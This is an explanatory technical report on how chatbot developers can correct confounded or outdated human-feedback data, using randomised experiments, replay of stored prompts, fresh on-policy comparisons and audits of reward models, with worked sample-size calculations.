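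Most of the recent work on proxies concerns sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the previous situation and action as one proxy, much like last month's choice of model. The paper tests its method in simulations and applies it to a German family survey to find strategies for long-term relationship satisfaction. The survey data are realistic, but there is no known answer to check the result against.

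Other recent results come only from simulations or numerical examples. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies to correct the rewards in a learned model of the environment. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that earned 65% more reward under confounding by adjusting for proxies. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines instruments and proxies from several datasets, none of which is sufficient alone. This could suit a developer whose logs come from different products, but it also requires knowing which causal relationships are the same in all of them.

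### Tests on language models

None of these bounds or proxy methods appears to have been tested on human feedback about a chatbot's responses. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) says that most reinforcement learning research does not consider hidden confounders. The closest test of an instrument is Loghmani's work on DeconfoundLM, which trained language models on headlines with simulated outcomes.

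*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) trains language models on deliberately confounded data. Its doubly robust method combines a large confounded dataset with a small randomised one, and does not use instruments or proxies. The method still worked when the researchers reversed every outcome in the confounded data, but a method without the randomised data did not.

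## How much fresh or randomised feedback is needed?

About 3,000 randomised ratings are enough to detect a five-point difference in approval between two model versions. Training a reward model takes many more, because the model has to learn which kinds of response people prefer on which prompts. The amount also depends on which bias needs correcting, since fresh responses and random assignment correct different ones.

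| New data | Bias it removes | Bias that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the current model's responses | Errors from distribution shift | Confounding, if users still choose the model or if prompts and raters still change with the version |
| Random assignment of users to versions | Confounding by anything that affects which version a person uses | Confounding between users' tastes and their prompts |
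| Random assignment of responses to hired raters in the same period | Differences between the raters of different versions, including growing strictness | Differences between what raters and users want |
| Comparisons of an old and a new response to the same prompt by the same person | Differences in prompt difficulty and in raters' generosity | Effects of a changing mix of prompts or tastes |

None of the four corrects selective feedback, which would require ratings from most of a random sample of users.

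### Detecting a five-point difference

Suppose users approve of 60% of the old version's responses and 65% of the new one's. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of ratings needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 ratings of each version, from different users. A difference half as large would take about four times as many. To detect a five-point difference separately in each of ten kinds of prompt, the developer would need about 29,000 ratings in total.

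A paired design needs fewer judgements. If each person judges both versions' responses to the same prompt, only people who approve of one response but not the other provide evidence of a difference. Suppose 15% approve only of the new response and 10% only of the old one. The developer then needs 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 780 people, who make about 1,560 judgements in total. That is about half as many as in the unpaired test.

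By the same arithmetic, if confounding shifts the estimated difference by 3 points, even a log with millions of ratings is only about as accurate as a randomised test with 520 ratings of each version.

### Combining a small experiment with a large log

A developer who can afford only a small experiment may still get some use from a confounded log. Jin and Syrgkanis study a design with three sources of data: a large log in which users chose their own model, a small experiment in which the developer assigned models at random, and replay, which means running each model on stored prompts to see what it would write. The design rests on five assumptions:

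| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigns models at random | Users switch away from their assigned model |
| Replay gives the same mix of responses as live use, and the experiment covers those responses | The stored input lacks remembered text, or a web search returns different results |
| People rate a given response to a given prompt the same way in the log, in the experiment and after launch | Raters become stricter over time |
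| Once the input and the model are fixed, a user's hidden tastes don't affect the response | The user steers the model over several turns |
| The experiment's prompts are typical of the ones the developer cares about | Only certain kinds of user take part |

Their proof that the experiment and replay are enough to find each model's value has four steps:

1. Random assignment keeps users' tastes from affecting which model they get, and with the input fixed, tastes don't affect what that model writes. The people who see a given response are therefore a fair sample of everyone who sends that prompt.
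2. Their average rating of response m to prompt x, written r*(x, m), is then free of confounding. Since people rate the same way after launch, it is also the average rating that m would get if the developer gave everyone the same model.
3. Replay shows how often model a writes each response. Averaging r* over the replayed responses gives the model's value on that prompt, q(x, a).
4. Averaging q(x, a) over the experiment's prompts gives the model's overall value, μ(a).

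For example, suppose users in the experiment approve of 70% of concise answers and 65% of long ones. If replay shows that one model is concise 90% of the time and another 20%, their expected approval rates are 69.5% and 66%. The calculation doesn't use the log, so confounding in the log doesn't affect the result.

For a model that took part in the experiment, the plain average of its randomised ratings is already an unbiased estimate of its value. Jin and Syrgkanis say that the experiment and replay are both required, but for such a model replay only makes the estimate more precise. If 200 ratings are split evenly among 20 models, each model has only ten, and its average has a standard error of about 15 points. With replay, a rating of one model's concise answer also helps to estimate the value of every other model that writes concise answers.

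The function r* is also a reward model, trained only on randomised ratings. The theorem covers only models in the experiment, but the same reasoning would apply to a later version if the experiment included the kinds of response that version produces.

### Six ways to use the log

The log can still reduce random error. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six methods that rely on it to different degrees. In their main test, each method recommended a model to summarise each news article. Regret is the reward lost by following the recommendation instead of choosing the best model for each article. The last column shows how far each method's regret was above the lowest regret in the same setting, averaged over 48 settings.

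| Method | How it uses the data | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|
| CVCI (cross-validated causal inference) | Fits one reward model to both sources, with a weight on the log that predicts held-out experimental ratings best | 4.8% |
| Log only | Fits the reward model to the log | 7.9% |
| Grounded | Fits the log, then uses the experiment to correct the predictions | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | Fits the reward model to the experiment | 8.8% |
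| CVCI-Residual | Fits the log, then fits the remaining error with both sources | 24.0% |
| Representation | Learns text features from the log's extra labels, then fits ratings from the experiment | 77.6% |

In its simplest form, the grounded method takes a weighted average of the two sources:

estimate = (n × experiment's average + λ × log's average) / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of randomised ratings and λ sets the weight given to the log. If approval is 70% in the experiment and 82% in the log, and λ is 50, the estimate is 74% with 100 randomised ratings and 70.6% with 1,000. The log makes the estimate less noisy when there are few randomised ratings, and its influence shrinks as more are collected.

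The summarisation test used 48 difficult news articles, 20 summarising systems and an AI judge. The researchers invented four types of user who weighted faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness differently, and built the log so that a user's type could influence the choice of system. With 2,000 log records, raising the number of randomised ratings from 20 to 200 reduced the regret of the experiment-only method from 1.70 to 1.21 points out of 100, while the regret of CVCI stayed at 1.28. A few hundred randomised ratings were therefore enough to make the log unnecessary.

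These differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet with 20 randomised ratings its regret was 1.70 in the tests with 2,000 log records and 1.40 in those with 20,000. The confounding also seems to have done little damage, because the log-only method was nearly as good as CVCI. The test is therefore weak evidence about how large an experiment a developer needs when confounding is severe.

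The best method also depended on the task:

- **A stricter reward.** When the researchers made the reward close to pass-or-fail and had each type of user care mostly about one quality, the experiment-only method did best, with an average regret of 3.76 compared with 4.23 for CVCI and 4.77 for the log alone. User types then differed more in what they wanted, so confounding by type probably mattered more.
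- **Estimating each system's average value.** The representation method was the worst at recommending systems but the best at this, with an error of about 2 points. The log-only method was off by 4.8 points, and a doubly robust correction using 800 randomised ratings reduced this to 3.1.
- **Choosing a coding agent.** On real software issues, with 100 randomised ratings, the representation method had the lowest regret when the reward depended on qualities such as the size of the code change. Once more than about a quarter of the weight was on whether the change fixed the problem, methods that used the log's ratings did better. The features learned from the log described the code changes well but said little about whether they worked.

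In a simulation with known rewards, CVCI performed best in all six settings when it had 20,000 log records and 20 randomised ratings. With 100 randomised ratings, the method that used only the experiment performed best in five of the six. Most margins were below 0.2 points, so some of these results may be due to chance. Jin and Syrgkanis also created every log and experiment by resampling stored outputs, so their sample sizes are not recommendations for tests with real users.

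### Where replay stops working

A user's tastes can affect later responses in a conversation. For example, a user who likes jargon may ask for more of it in the second turn. If the developer stores the whole conversation up to that point, it can still use replay to see what a new model would write next. But it can't replay the rest of the conversation, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model, and it doesn't know how the user would have answered the new one.

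OpenAI already uses replay in this limited way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues keep the beginning of a stored conversation fixed and have a candidate model write the next response. They use the results to estimate how often the model would misbehave, not how users would rate it. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports that the company analysed about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4, all from users who let it use their data to improve models. Those users may differ from the rest, so even a very large replay may not represent all users.

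Memory causes a similar problem even if the developer stores the remembered text, because a new version might have chosen to remember different things.

### What fresh responses add

Random assignment doesn't help with responses that are missing from the data. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse how much a developer gains by collecting new comparisons after every update. Their measure of coverage, C, compares how much response features vary under the ideal policy and the policy that produced the data. If the ideal policy includes a worked example in half of its responses and the old model does so in one in 1,000, the variances are about 0.25 and 0.001, so C is about 250.

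To get within an error of ε of the ideal policy's parameters, the number of comparisons grows as follows:

- **All comparisons from the first model:** at least C/ε² in the worst case
- **New comparisons after every update:** the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε)

R limits how far the ideal policy can be from the first model. With C = 250, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 25,000 and 4,900. The second figure is lower because each update produces a policy closer to the ideal one, and the new policy's responses are more informative for the next update. The first batch still has to be large, roughly in proportion to C, or the first update may not improve coverage.

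These formulas show how the number of comparisons needed grows, but they don't give the actual number because they leave out constants and logarithmic factors. One constant in the proof is about 2,800 even under favourable assumptions. The theory also assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, that the policy has a simple mathematical form, and that the rater never changes. It therefore covers data that are out of date but not data that are confounded.

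Kim and colleagues also tested the idea with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a reward model in place of human raters. They trained one copy with direct preference optimisation for three passes over fixed data and another for three rounds with new responses each time. An AI judge then compared each copy with GPT-4 Turbo, adjusting for length:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Three passes over fixed data | 41.3% |
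| One round of fresh data | 39.8% |
| Two rounds | 43.2% |
| Three rounds | 45.4% |

The gain from fresh data was 4.2 points, or 2.4 without the adjustment for length. Each copy did better than the other on three of six tests of general ability. In a separate summarisation experiment with five runs of each method, training on first-round data stopped helping after one pass, while training on fresh data continued to help.

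Fresh responses also meant more labels, because the reward model judged new pairs in every round. A fairer test would give the copy trained on fixed data three times as many first-round comparisons. Wolf and colleagues held the number of comparisons constant in their simulation and still found a benefit from fresh responses, so at least some of the gain probably comes from the fresh responses themselves.

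Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger saving. Their method updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, which extrapolates well beyond their data.

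Freshness was only part of the reason. For each prompt, the method drew 16 responses and asked for a judgement on the pair whose outcome was most uncertain, according to 100 small networks added to the reward model. For example, it would avoid asking a rater to choose between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and might ask about "positive" and "Neutral" instead. The team also changed the training algorithm to prevent a collapse in quality. A large reward model simulated the raters, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform with people who get tired or change their minds.

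### Auditing an old reward model

A developer may not need to retrain a reward model for every version. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose collecting a small number of trusted labels on the new version's responses and checking whether

average of (trusted label − predicted label) = 0

If the average clearly differs from zero, the developer recalibrates the predictions or stops using them to estimate that version's quality. By the earlier calculation, detecting a five-point error in predicted approval would take about 750 ratings. That is half the number needed per version in the unpaired test, because only one group has sampling error.

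The researchers tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful. An AI judge scored fresh responses, and GPT-5 provided the trusted labels. With labels for only 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly. The audit also flagged the unhelpful policy, which the calibrated scores overrated by 0.31. Reweighting old responses ranked 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing, even after the researchers stabilised the weights.

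This is good evidence that fresh responses with a few labels can be more useful than a large reweighted log, although it doesn't show how closely GPT-5's labels match people's. The audit also requires less of a reward model than reinforcement learning does. A reward model that overrates long answers by 10 points and underrates equally common short ones by 10 would pass the audit because its errors cancel out on average, but a policy trained on it would learn to write long answers.

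### Comparing old and new responses directly

Companies already ask users to compare responses. Google's *Feedback policies* says that AI Studio users may occasionally see two responses and choose one. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes a ChatGPT message that begins "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT" and asks which response the user prefers.

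For a fair comparison, both versions should answer the same input, and their responses should be shown in random order. The interface shouldn't identify the new version, and it should display both responses the same way, because differences in display affected votes on compar:IA.

Comparing each version only with the one before it lets errors build up. A win rate from 780 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Chaining nine of these win rates to estimate how often the tenth version would beat the first gives a standard error of about 5 points if the two are close in quality. The chain also depends on the Bradley–Terry formula, which fails when preferences form a cycle. Comparing every new version with the same old one avoids both problems, but once the new versions win nearly every time, the developer needs a stronger opponent to tell them apart.

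Users may not cooperate. The user who wrote the forum post deletes the chat whenever a feedback request appears. In another post, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user reports skipping the question or choosing at random when short of time. Two complaints can't show how common this is. If a fifth of people choose at random, the better version's lead shrinks by a fifth, and the developer needs about 56% more comparisons to detect it. Skipping is harder to correct for, because people who skip may have different preferences from those who answer.

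### What the data cost

A randomised test gives some users a worse response than they would otherwise have received. The number of users affected depends mostly on how the developer collects ratings. If users rate 1% of responses, getting 1,470 ratings of the new version takes 147,000 responses. If the new version is 5 percentage points worse, about 7,350 of those will disappoint users whom the old version would have satisfied. If the developer instead asks for ratings and half of users answer, the test takes 2,940 responses and disappoints about 147 people. Asking also reduces selective feedback, though it interrupts more people.

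Collecting fresh data also takes time, because raters can't judge a version until it exists. A simulated rater can answer after every batch of 64 comparisons, but a company with human raters would have to keep them available throughout training or accept fewer updates. Meta's tests on users typically took a week for each version.

The next version may be ready by the time a developer has enough labels. The accuracy of Meta's reward model on new comparisons fell close to guessing within a month. But randomised ratings are still worth keeping, at least until raters' standards change. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that adding an existing set of comparisons to newly collected ones consistently improves learning.

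A developer could also continuously randomise a small share of traffic instead of starting a new experiment for each release. If it randomised 1% of a million daily responses and users rated 1% of those, it would collect 100 ratings a day and need 29 days to detect a five-point difference. If it asked everyone who received a randomised response for a rating and half answered, it would have enough in less than a day.
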